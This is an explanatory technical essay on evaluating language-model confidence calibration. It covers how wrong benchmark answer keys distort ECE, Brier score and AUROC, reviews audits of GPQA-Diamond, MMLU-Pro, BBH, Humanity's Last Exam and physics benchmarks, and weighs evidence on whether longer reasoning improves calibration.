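When the answer key is wrong, an evaluator can mark a correct answer as an error, however carefully they read and compare the answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 970 right and states a confidence of 0.97 every time, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the key is wrong on 50 questions chosen at random, the model will have answered about 48 of those correctly. The evaluation marks these answers wrong along with the 30 real mistakes, so about 62% of the marked errors are correct answers. Measured accuracy falls to about 92%, and the model looks overconfident by about 0.05.

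### What wrong keys do to each score

Because the model states the same confidence throughout, all of this apparent overconfidence counts toward the ECE, which rises from 0 to about 0.05. The Brier score rises from 0.029 to 0.075. Wrong keys can also hide a calibration error. If the same model always stated a confidence of 0.92, it would be underconfident by 0.05, but its measured ECE would be almost zero.

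AUROC suffers more. Suppose a separate signal has an AUROC of 0.90 for the model's real mistakes. Only 38% of the marked errors are real mistakes. The other 62% are correct answers, which the signal ranks no lower than any other correct answer, so each of them loses to a randomly chosen correct answer only half the time:

0.38 × 0.90 + 0.62 × 0.50 ≈ 0.65

An excellent signal therefore looks mediocre. The table repeats the calculation for models of different accuracy, always with 5% of keys wrong.

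| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent overconfidence of a calibrated model | Marked errors that are correct answers | Measured AUROC (true value 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.03 | 7% | 0.87 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.04 | 17% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.05 | 31% | 0.78 |
| 97% | 92% | 0.05 | 62% | 0.65 |
| 99% | 94% | 0.05 | 83% | 0.57 |

As with other marking errors, the distortion is larger for more accurate models, because they make fewer real mistakes. Even if only 1% of keys were wrong, the measured AUROC for the 97% accurate model would be 0.80 instead of 0.90.

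Selective accuracy has a ceiling of about 95% in this example, since one in 20 kept answers has a wrong key. At 80% coverage, a perfect signal would raise the model's true accuracy from 97% to 100%, and its measured accuracy from 92% to 95%. The gain is almost the same, so selective accuracy still shows that the signal helps. But coverage at a target accuracy can drop sharply. If the target is 96%, the model's true accuracy is high enough for it to answer every question, yet almost no threshold would meet the target on the faulty key. Measured AURC is 0.05 plus 0.95 times the true AURC.

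Because of this ceiling, the SELFDOUBT result that 96.1% of answers without hedging were marked correct may understate how well the rule works. Some of the other 3.9% may be correct answers with wrong keys. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 98.1%, so at most about 2% of the keys for those answers can be wrong, unless some of Claude's answers matched wrong keys.

### Faulty questions and low confidence

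The calculations above assume that the signal is independent of which keys are wrong. That is reasonable when the question is clear and only the key is wrong, because the model is not shown the key. The assumption may fail when the question is ambiguous or contradictory, because such a question may lower the model's confidence.

A signal that only detects faulty questions can then appear to detect the model's mistakes. If the signal in the first example is low on the 50 questions with bad keys and high on all the others, its measured AUROC is about 0.82. Its true AUROC is 0.5, so it is useless for finding the model's real mistakes.

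*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a re-check of all 2,500 items in Humanity's Last Exam, provides some evidence on both effects. Specialists separately judged each item's question, answer and worked solution. Several models also attempted each question, and another group of experts made the decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Where a fault looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and other experts settled on a final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were unresolved.

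The next table covers text-only questions whose wording or answer they changed. Calibration error is the benchmark's usual root-mean-square measure.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 63% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 59% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 74% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 70% | 28% |
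| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 43% | 83% | 47% |

For every model, calibration error fell by about as many points as accuracy rose. So the models' confidence must have changed little, and most of the improvement came from the new correctness labels. Across all text-only questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45% to 36%.

These gains may be somewhat overestimated. Models helped flag questions and supplied some of the proposed fixes, so the new keys may match models' answers more closely than keys from experts working without models.

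Zhai and colleagues also compared each model's confidence on the original and repaired versions of questions with faulty wording. Every model's average confidence was higher on the repaired versions, by 1.8 to 11.1 percentage points. The paper's abstract also links lower confidence to wrong reference answers, but the comparison covers only faulty wording. If only the answer key changes, the model receives the same question, so there is no reason for its confidence to change.

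Using low confidence to find faults would therefore miss most of those in this benchmark. Most of the questions that failed the first check had valid wording, but only about half had a fully valid answer. In every subject, the most common fault in the answers was that they were incorrect.

### GPQA-Diamond

David Rein, who led the work on GPQA, expects some Diamond questions to contain mistakes. In the NYU blog post, he puts the share with an objectively correct answer between 74% and 100%. The lower figure is the adjusted expert agreement on the whole collection. The upper figure would hold if every expert who picked the writer's answer did so for the right reason. Rein thinks experts rarely agree with a key by mistake, but he had no data on how often it happens.

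The best model's current score of 96.3% narrows this range to at most about seven wrong keys, unless the model picks the keyed answer on some faulty questions. Rein explains that this could happen because question writers' mistakes are often predictable, for example when they rely on a common misconception or make an obvious typing error. One quantum physics question misused a technical term and contained a wrong formula, but a physicist told Rein that the intended answer was still identifiable.

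Rein suggests treating expert agreement as a ceiling. Above it, a rising score increasingly reflects skill at predicting question writers' mistakes. A confidence of 0.9 could therefore mean the probability that the answer is true or the probability that it matches the key, and these can be very different on a faulty question. A model that confidently gives the key's wrong answer looks well calibrated.

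In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models match the answer key less often than weaker ones. Their method flagged six of 165 Diamond questions. One was about which of four molecules has a certain symmetry, and the leading alternative to its keyed answer was triisopropyl borate.

They count all six questions as false alarms because they had no specialists to judge them and assumed that every GPQA key was correct. Their explanation is that weak models guess, while stronger models have enough knowledge to be misled by the same wrong option. This is plausible because GPQA's wrong options are meant to be tempting. But a wrong key would produce the same pattern, so an expert needs to check the six questions.

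### MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro took many of its questions from MMLU and may have inherited some of its errors. An expert re-check called MMLU-Redux put the share of faulty MMLU questions at 6.49% (cited in *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026).

The filter that removed MMLU's easier questions could have concentrated these errors, because models tend to "fail" questions with wrong keys, which makes those questions more likely to survive. If 6.49% of the original 13,937 questions were faulty (about 900) and all of them survived, they would have made up 11% of the 8,051 that remained. This is the worst case before the expert check that followed, which removed an unknown number of the faulty questions.

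Error rates probably also vary a lot by subject. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports only two bad questions among MMLU's 270 high-school mathematics questions.

Land and Bikel found direct evidence of wrong keys in MMLU-Pro when they traced some of the errors in newer benchmarks back to it. JudgeBench, a test of how well AI systems judge answers, uses MMLU-Pro's key for its knowledge questions, and their method flagged 14 of the 97 such questions it could analyse. That share can't be applied to MMLU-Pro as a whole, because the 97 questions are a small selection made for another purpose and a flag is not a confirmed error.

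### BBH

Vendrow and colleagues checked 200 questions from each of three tasks that are also in BBH: counting objects, deducing the order of a few objects, and following directions. They gave the questions to a range of models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They removed nine badly written questions from one task and none from the other two, and found no wrong keys.

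The method found only nine faulty questions out of 600, but before the clean-up they caused 24% of the models' errors on the task they came from. There may be more, because the method can't find a faulty question on which every model matches the key.

The three tasks probably have fewer errors in their answer keys than the rest of BBH, because a program generated their questions and answers. Other BBH tasks, such as choosing the film most similar to four others, depend more on judgement, so their keys are easier to dispute.

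The same study covered 15 benchmarks, and on most of them bad questions or wrong keys caused the majority of errors. For SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. But nearly every model still made some real mistakes, so a score close to the ceiling does not prove that all the remaining errors come from the answer key.

### Physicists re-grade six benchmarks

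In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers, mostly from Yale, examine apparent errors in their own subfields on six physics benchmarks. They attributed each case to the model, the grader or the benchmark. The benchmark category covers wrong reference answers and ambiguous or incomplete questions.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after |
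|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

The physicists examined 152 apparent errors on the last three benchmarks in the table and attributed only four to the model. Most of the faults on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics came from graders that rejected equivalent formulas. On UGPhysics, 18 of 22 cases were faults in the benchmark itself.

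CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory, gives the cleanest estimate of how faulty questions and keys affect scores, because the grading method stayed the same and the team repaired 29 questions and dropped only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose by 26 points after these changes. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 examined questions before anyone repaired their wording. Most of the rise on CritPt came from new grading and from reference answers that the physicists derived themselves, and the study can't separate these two effects.

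The HLE-Physics result calls for more caution. On that benchmark and the last three in the table, team members examined only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had missed on every attempt, and excluded the ones they judged faulty. GPT-5.6-Sol's HLE-Physics score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions (about 95 correct) to 78.7% on 116 questions (about 91 correct) because most of the 86 questions removed were ones it had been getting wrong.

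Choosing which questions to audit by one model's errors also favours that model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have two equally defensible answers, and two models each match the key on half of them, independently of each other. Both also get 90% of the other 900 right, so both score 86%. If an auditor removes only the 50 ambiguous questions that the first model missed, its score rises to 90.5% and the second model's to 87.9%, a gap of 2.6 points between two equally good models.

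### Do key errors affect all models alike?

One defence of imperfect benchmarks is that every model is graded against the same wrong keys, so comparisons between models remain fair. A study by Nananukul and Kejriwal offers a test of this. They ran 12 models on 3,076 medical questions and had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys of 612 of them: the 107 that every model missed, 445 on which the four best models disagreed, and 60 that every model answered correctly.

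The auditor saw the questions in mixed order, without any model's answers, and chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer then tried to defend each key the auditor had flagged. Of the 125 flags that remained, 65 were on questions that every model missed, 60 were on questions that divided the best models, and none were on questions that every model solved. Only 22 of the flagged keys were judged plainly wrong. Most of the others were ambiguous or had an equally good alternative. No clinician reviewed these verdicts.

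Removing all 125 questions raised each model's accuracy by two to three points. It changed the ranking only by breaking a tie between DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had both scored 86.83% and now scored 89.87% and 89.56%.

The corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam also supports the defence. The seven models with full results kept the same order by calibration error, and the same order by accuracy except that one tie broke.

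Model rankings have changed after corrections to some benchmarks, though this may have more to do with grading than with answer keys. Stanford AI Lab describes how DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest to second place on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after a revision removed the faulty questions. But in a separate check of 100 GSM8K questions, 93% of the faults were grading problems, such as rejecting "$4.00" when the key had "4". A model that uses the rejected format more often loses more points than others. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first of three models, but grader errors were the main problem there, and the audit had chosen questions based on that model's errors.

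So the defence works fairly well for ranking models by accuracy, but much less well for judging confidence signals, because the same wrong keys make up a larger share of a strong model's errors. In the medical study, the 65 flagged questions that every model missed account for 18% of Qwen 3.7 Plus's marked errors (about 360) but only 6% of Llama 3.1 8B's (about 1,070). If a signal worked equally well on both models, its measured AUROC would usually fall further for Qwen, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the signal stops working as models improve.

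Even if the error rate in the answer keys is the same for every model, it can still distort a claim about how well calibrated one model is. If a model's measured overconfidence is 0.04 and perhaps 4% of the keys are wrong, the result is compatible with perfect calibration, regardless of how other models score.

### Ways to find bad keys

Expert review is the most trustworthy method, but experts also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues re-labelled 100 of the questions that MMLU-Redux covers. The two sets of labels differed on only one question, where an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Review is also expensive. GPQA paid experts nearly $100 an hour, so having two experts each spend an hour on every one of the 198 Diamond questions would cost about $40,000.

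Most audits therefore use models to decide which questions people should look at. The simplest approach is to look for questions where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. In the medical study, all 12 models missed 107 questions, and at least eight of them chose the same answer on 94 of these. The audit upheld a complaint about the key on 59 of those 94 questions, and the second reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer on only 45. So the key passed the audit on more than a third of the questions where the models agreed.

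Item statistics use results from many models, including weak ones. On a sound question, models with high overall scores should match the key more often than models with low scores. If eight of the ten weakest models match the key but only two of the ten strongest do, the question or its key is probably wrong. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) ranks questions by several correlations of this kind, and experts then check those at the top. On nine benchmarks, they confirmed up to 84% of the 50 highest-ranked questions as faulty. Each statistic flagged a different set of faulty questions, so combining the statistics helps.

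Land and Bikel use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions together. Their formula for the probability that a model matches the key is:

P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the probability changes with ability. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, so c is the probability for a very weak model and d is that for a very strong one. For each question, they fit the formula once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They flag the question if the second version fits the models' results better, because this means that stronger models agree with the key less often.

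They applied this method to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each answer key and judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most strongly flagged questions. Simply counting how many of the ten strongest models missed a question did almost as well, at 91.5%. The method also needs many models, since precision among the top 100 flags fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

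Agreement with wrong answer keys can also be a sign that a model has learned the benchmark. One reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference questions, compared with 38% for its peers. This is hard to explain by general ability, since stronger models tended to reject the same labels, but it doesn't prove that the model trained on those questions.

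*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) replaces every option except the keyed answer with the name of an unrelated city, and flags the question for human review if a model still doesn't choose the keyed answer. The flags showed some agreement with the expert labels in MMLU-Redux. This test seems poorly suited to finding plainly wrong keys. If the gas question were wrongly keyed "halve", a model choosing between "halve" and three cities would probably still pick "halve".

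### When confidence cleans the benchmark that scores it

It is circular to clean a benchmark using a model's confidence and then score that confidence on the cleaned benchmark. Suppose all the answer keys are right, and a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. It is highly confident in 800 of its correct answers and in 40 of its 100 mistakes, which gives an AUROC of 0.74. An evaluator then decides that a confident answer marked wrong probably means a bad key, and drops those 40 questions, which are exactly the mistakes that the confidence signal failed to detect. The AUROC rises to 0.94, and the accuracy of highly confident answers rises from 95% to 100%.

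Using other models' confidence or agreement reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Models learn from much of the same text and can share a misconception, so a panel may reject a correct key for the same reason as the model under test. Land and Bikel checked a related risk by removing GPT-5.4, which had also supplied their reference labels, from the panel. The ranking of suspicious questions hardly changed, but they point out that this can't rule out a bias the whole panel shares.

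An individual model's uncertainty is also an unreliable way to identify flawed questions. Song and Park measured how evenly each model spread probability over the options it had not chosen. Different models' values for the same questions were almost uncorrelated, so Song and Park used the measure only to describe whole benchmarks.

Model confidence can still be used to choose which questions people check first, but not which ones they remove. The reviewers should not see the model's answer or its confidence. They should also get a random sample of the answers marked correct, mixed in with those marked wrong, so that they can find wrong answers that were marked correct because they matched an error in the key.

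For the best models on GPQA-Diamond, this is cheap. A model with a score of 96.3% has about seven marked errors, and two experts spending an hour on each would cost about $1,400 at GPQA's rates. Adding 50 answers marked correct would bring the total to about $11,000. On MMLU-Pro, the evaluator can review a random sample of marked errors and estimate v, the share that are real mistakes. If the wrong keys are unrelated to the signal and few false answers match them, the earlier formula for marking errors gives a true AUROC of approximately:

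0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / v

In the first example, v is 0.38 and the measured AUROC is 0.65, so the correction recovers a true value of about 0.90. The correction is imprecise when v is small, because it magnifies any sampling error in the measured AUROC. It also fails when the signal responds to ambiguous questions. In that case the evaluator should report the AUROC twice, once with the original key and once without the questions that reviewers rejected.

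## Whether longer reasoning improves calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones in almost every comparison, but *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. These results can both hold because the first paper compared different kinds of model, while the second gave the same models more reasoning and relied heavily on questions the models got wrong.

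### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Yoon and colleagues compared each of six reasoning models, with about 32 billion parameters, with a non-reasoning model built on the same base. They drew 1,000 questions from each of six sets: the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, and two sets of short general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. They prompted every model to solve the question, assess its confidence, and pick one of ten labelled levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

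The paper counts a win only if the reasoning model does better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC, and it reports 33 wins out of 36. Its full results show only 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions. Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures on every dataset, which looks like a copying error.

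The table gives three other pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, with the reasoning model second. The "constant" column gives the Brier score each model would get if it always stated its own accuracy as its confidence.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-mathematical | Qwen2.5 | 56.0% | 0.230 | 0.283 | 0.246 | 0.636 |
| Non-mathematical | R1-Distill-Qwen | 64.6% | 0.039 | 0.213 | 0.229 | 0.654 |
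| Non-mathematical | GLM-4 | 63.7% | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.231 | 0.626 |
| Non-mathematical | GLM-Z1 | 66.9% | 0.124 | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.648 |
| Non-mathematical | EXAONE-3.5 | 49.8% | 0.285 | 0.324 | 0.250 | 0.590 |
| Non-mathematical | EXAONE-Deep | 58.0% | 0.191 | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.648 |
| Mathematical | Qwen2.5 | 66.9% | 0.094 | 0.170 | 0.221 | 0.806 |
| Mathematical | R1-Distill-Qwen | 78.5% | 0.105 | 0.121 | 0.169 | 0.842 |
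| Mathematical | GLM-4 | 80.2% | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.159 | 0.794 |
| Mathematical | GLM-Z1 | 86.1% | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.120 | 0.783 |
| Mathematical | EXAONE-3.5 | 59.8% | 0.156 | 0.243 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Mathematical | EXAONE-Deep | 80.9% | 0.036 | 0.110 | 0.155 | 0.776 |

Calibration clearly improved on the non-mathematical questions. All three ordinary models did worse than a constant confidence would have, and all three reasoning models closed most or all of that gap. Discrimination improved much less. For the Qwen and GLM pairs, AUROC rose by only about 0.02, which could be due to chance with 1,000 questions.

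On the mathematical questions, higher accuracy explains the reasoning models' better Brier scores in the Qwen and GLM pairs. R1-Distill-Qwen's score was 0.049 better than Qwen2.5's, but its higher accuracy alone would have improved the Brier score of a constant confidence by 0.053. Only the EXAONE pair improved by clearly more than its gain in accuracy would explain.

However, accuracy can't explain the general-knowledge results. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4, yet its ECE was 0.037 lower and its AUROC 0.078 higher.

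Yoon and colleagues attribute the ordinary models' three AUROC wins to the multiple-choice format. These models tended to choose the 95% level when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and the 85% level when they had to pick the closest one. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage, but it seems a legitimate signal on a multiple-choice benchmark, because not finding an answer among the options is evidence that it is wrong. The signal would disappear with free-form answers.

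### GPQA-Diamond and lucky guesses

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison on GPQA-Diamond and asked models for their confidence as a percentage. The distilled models had learned from the traces of a stronger reasoning model, and the RL models had also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC | AUROC adjusted for guessing |
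|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Ordinary | 35.8% | 0.469 | 0.83 | 0.637 | 0.84 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 54.0% | 0.244 | 0.78 | 0.737 | 0.83 |
| DeepCoder-14B | RL | 56.1% | 0.225 | 0.79 | 0.779 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 39.4% | 0.411 | 0.81 | 0.603 | 0.71 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 62.6% | 0.217 | 0.84 | 0.798 | 0.87 |
| Skywork-32B | RL | 63.6% | 0.174 | 0.81 | 0.790 | 0.86 |
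| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 48.5% | 0.354 | 0.84 | 0.719 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL | 68.7% | 0.082 | 0.77 | 0.793 | 0.85 |

The large drop in ECE mostly reflects higher accuracy. If nearly all of a model's calibration error is overconfidence, its accuracy plus ECE roughly equals its mean confidence. That sum stays between 0.77 and 0.84 while accuracy ranges from 36% to 69%, so mean confidence seems to have been about the same across models.

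AUROC also rose, but lucky guesses, which lower it most for weak models, could account for much of the increase. The last column assumes the extreme case, in which every error comes from guessing evenly among four options. Writing L for the share of correct answers that are lucky, the adjustment is:

adjusted AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − L)

After this adjustment, DeepSeek-R1 is no better than DeepSeek-V3, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is no better than Qwen2.5-14B. The 32B models still improve from 0.71 to 0.87. Real models also make mistakes because of misconceptions, so the true effect of guessing is probably smaller than the adjustment implies.

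Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning (RL) improves calibration beyond distillation. On GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, the differences between the distilled and RL versions are too small to show this.

### The same two models with opposite results

Both studies include R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B. On TriviaQA, Yoon and colleagues found an ECE of 0.042 for the reasoning model and 0.129 for the ordinary one. Zeng and colleagues used two sets of harder factual questions, SimpleQA and FreshQA. On the questions both models answered, the reasoning model had a higher ECE (0.640 against 0.591), although accuracy was nearly the same.

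How the models were asked for their confidence may explain part of this. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a number instead of a labelled level, the reasoning model's ECE on TriviaQA rose to 0.184, close to the ordinary model's 0.195. On NonambigQA the two were almost equal, at 0.380 and 0.374. The reasoning model's calibration advantage therefore depended on the labelled scale. It was still better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when asked for a number, with an AUROC of 0.806 against 0.735 on TriviaQA.

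Reasoning training also made the models decline to answer less often. On the two factual sets, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 times and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B only 76 times. Reasoning models of this size got fewer than 4% of the questions right that only they attempted. The larger DeepSeek-R1 also declined less often than DeepSeek-V3, but it was better calibrated on the questions both answered, with an ECE of 0.317 compared with 0.496.

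### Reasoning and chat models at equal accuracy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* comes closest to controlling for accuracy. On LifeEval, its life-expectancy test, five reasoning models averaged 54.2% accuracy and six chat models 52.8%. Average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Stated confidence correlated with the true probability at an average of 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Answer-key errors can't explain the gap because LifeEval has no answer key, but some models' memory of the life tables may have contributed to it.

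It is less clear that long reasoning caused the difference. The study counts Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 as reasoning models, but they solved only 42% and 45% of the LSAT-AR logic puzzles, while the other three reasoning models solved at least 95%. This suggests the two Claude models answered without a long trace. Even so, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.040 on LifeEval, close to the average for the reasoning group.

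The reasoning and chat models differed much less on easier material. Their average ECEs were 0.10 and 0.12 on true-or-false questions, and 0.06 and 0.07 on science questions. On HaluEval, where models judge answers supplied to them, Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, had the highest ECE. Its mean confidence in those answers was 96%, but 52% of them were correct.

### Cutting and editing the trace

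Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the trace itself improves confidence. They cut each trace at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its tokens, and made the model give an answer and a confidence at each point. They used only the two general-knowledge sets, where accuracy stays fairly stable when reasoning stops early.

For the reasoning models, calibration and discrimination mostly improved steadily as the trace went on. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning. Confidence in this test always refers to a specific answer, even at 0% of the trace, whereas the confidence before reasoning in *CALIBER* (2026) estimates whether the model can solve the question.

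In a second experiment, Yoon's team removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. They used GPT-4.1 for the more difficult edits, which removed hedges such as "maybe" in one version and kept only the steps that supported the final answer in another. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Trace | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
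| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning trace harmed calibration the most. This shows that the model's confidence depends on what the trace contains, but not that a longer trace would improve calibration. The edit deleted the evidence against the answer, so the higher confidence is unsurprising.

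Removing hedges made the model more overconfident but improved its AUROC. After this edit, the model nearly always reported either 95% or 65% confidence, and its answers at 95% were usually right. GPT-4.1 did the editing and may have contributed to the higher AUROC, because if it could answer a question correctly itself, it could have phrased correct claims more firmly than incorrect ones.

Ordinary models also benefited from imitating this style of reasoning when Yoon and colleagues gave them three example traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. This is good evidence that the way a model reasons can improve its confidence estimates without further training.

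Simply prolonging the reasoning did not work as well. The team added "Wait," to the end of finished traces to make the reasoning models continue, and found no reliable improvement.

### More reasoning from the same model

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning settings, asked for confidence from 0 to 100, and averaged the two models' results. On GPQA, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced ECE by 5.5%, which appear to be percentage points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence rose by about 5 points, about half as much as their accuracy.

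Results on other benchmarks were less favourable. On StrategyQA, which requires several unstated reasoning steps, accuracy and ECE barely changed. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more, so the models' confidence must have increased faster than their accuracy. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which a model usually can't work out by reasoning.

The paper's claim about growing overconfidence also rests on questions that the models got wrong at every setting. ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from the low to the high setting. ECE equals mean confidence when every answer is wrong, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

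Higher confidence in wrong answers is worse for a user who receives one, but it doesn't show that calibration got worse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at low effort, states a confidence of 0.6 on each, and gets 60 right. At high effort, it states 0.8 on each and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated both times, but its confidence in its answers to the 20 questions it gets wrong both times has risen by 0.2.

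Wrong answer keys could also produce part of the rise. If a model gives the same correct answer at every setting but the key is wrong, the question is counted among its failures, even though more reasoning should rightly increase its confidence. If a fifth of the group had wrong keys and confidence on those questions rose by 10 points, that alone would raise the group's average by 2 points, as much as it rose for Claude.

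Mei and colleagues also gave each model's reasoning trace to a fresh copy of that model and asked it to look for flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. The share of Claude's answers with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled.

### Newer tests of reasoning effort

The 2026 benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues allows a cleaner test because GPT-5's accuracy barely changed with its reasoning setting. The table gives averages over three runs of 200 questions, with the standard deviation between runs for the Brier score.

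| GPT-5 setting | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 ± 0.016 | 0.188 |
| Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 ± 0.006 | 0.179 |
| High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 ± 0.010 | 0.183 |

Going from low to standard reasoning improved the Brier score by 0.024, and accuracy explains less than 0.01 of that. ECE hardly changed, so most of the improvement probably came from better discrimination. Going from standard to high made no clear difference.

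The evidence is thin, however. One confident mistake adds about 0.005 to the Brier score, so the whole gain equals about five fewer confident mistakes per run. At this scale, a few errors in the answer key could matter, and outsiders can't check for them because the questions are private. Half the questions ask for exact words from books or for facts the model can't know, unlike those in GPQA-Diamond or MMLU-Pro.

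Other studies also found no consistent benefit from more reasoning effort. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time but contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. Reasoning effort made no significant difference. By contrast, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence and less overconfidence on tasks with several valid solutions.

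Two papers whose titles suggest that reasoning harms calibration add little evidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) varied Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget from zero to 24,576 tokens. But it measured how accurately the model predicted labels such as the confidence experts had attached to climate statements, not whether the model's confidence in its own answers was justified. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) used 47 trick questions and varied the budget for only one small model. It reports overconfidence above 0.25 at every budget but an ECE of 0.015 at the largest. These figures can't both be right, because ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

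On GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA, Zeng and colleagues found that longer reasoning traces came with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. But hard questions tend to produce long traces, so this comparison across questions does not show what would happen if the model reasoned for longer about the same question.

None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra, the current leader on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-5's small gain may not carry over to it.

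### Lower calibration error without better judgement

A model can reduce its calibration error on a hard benchmark just by stating lower confidence. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's o1 had a mean confidence of 93%, an accuracy of 8.0% and an RMS calibration error of 83%. Its successor, o3, had a mean confidence of 55%, an accuracy of 20.3% and an RMS calibration error of 34%.

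Han's team then replaced o3's confidence values with random numbers between 0 and 100. The error was 36%, not significantly different from the error with o3's own values. The model's confidence was spread fairly evenly over the scale but had no clear relation to accuracy. The later re-check of this benchmark found many faulty questions and answers, so errors in the answer key may have hidden some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

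On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, o3's low confidence made it poorly calibrated. It got 96.7% right with a mean confidence of 84%, and its calibration error was 24%, compared with 4% for o1. Adding a few words to the prompt, asking the model to explain its confidence as well as its answer, reduced the error to 9%. This change was larger than most of the effects of reasoning effort described above.

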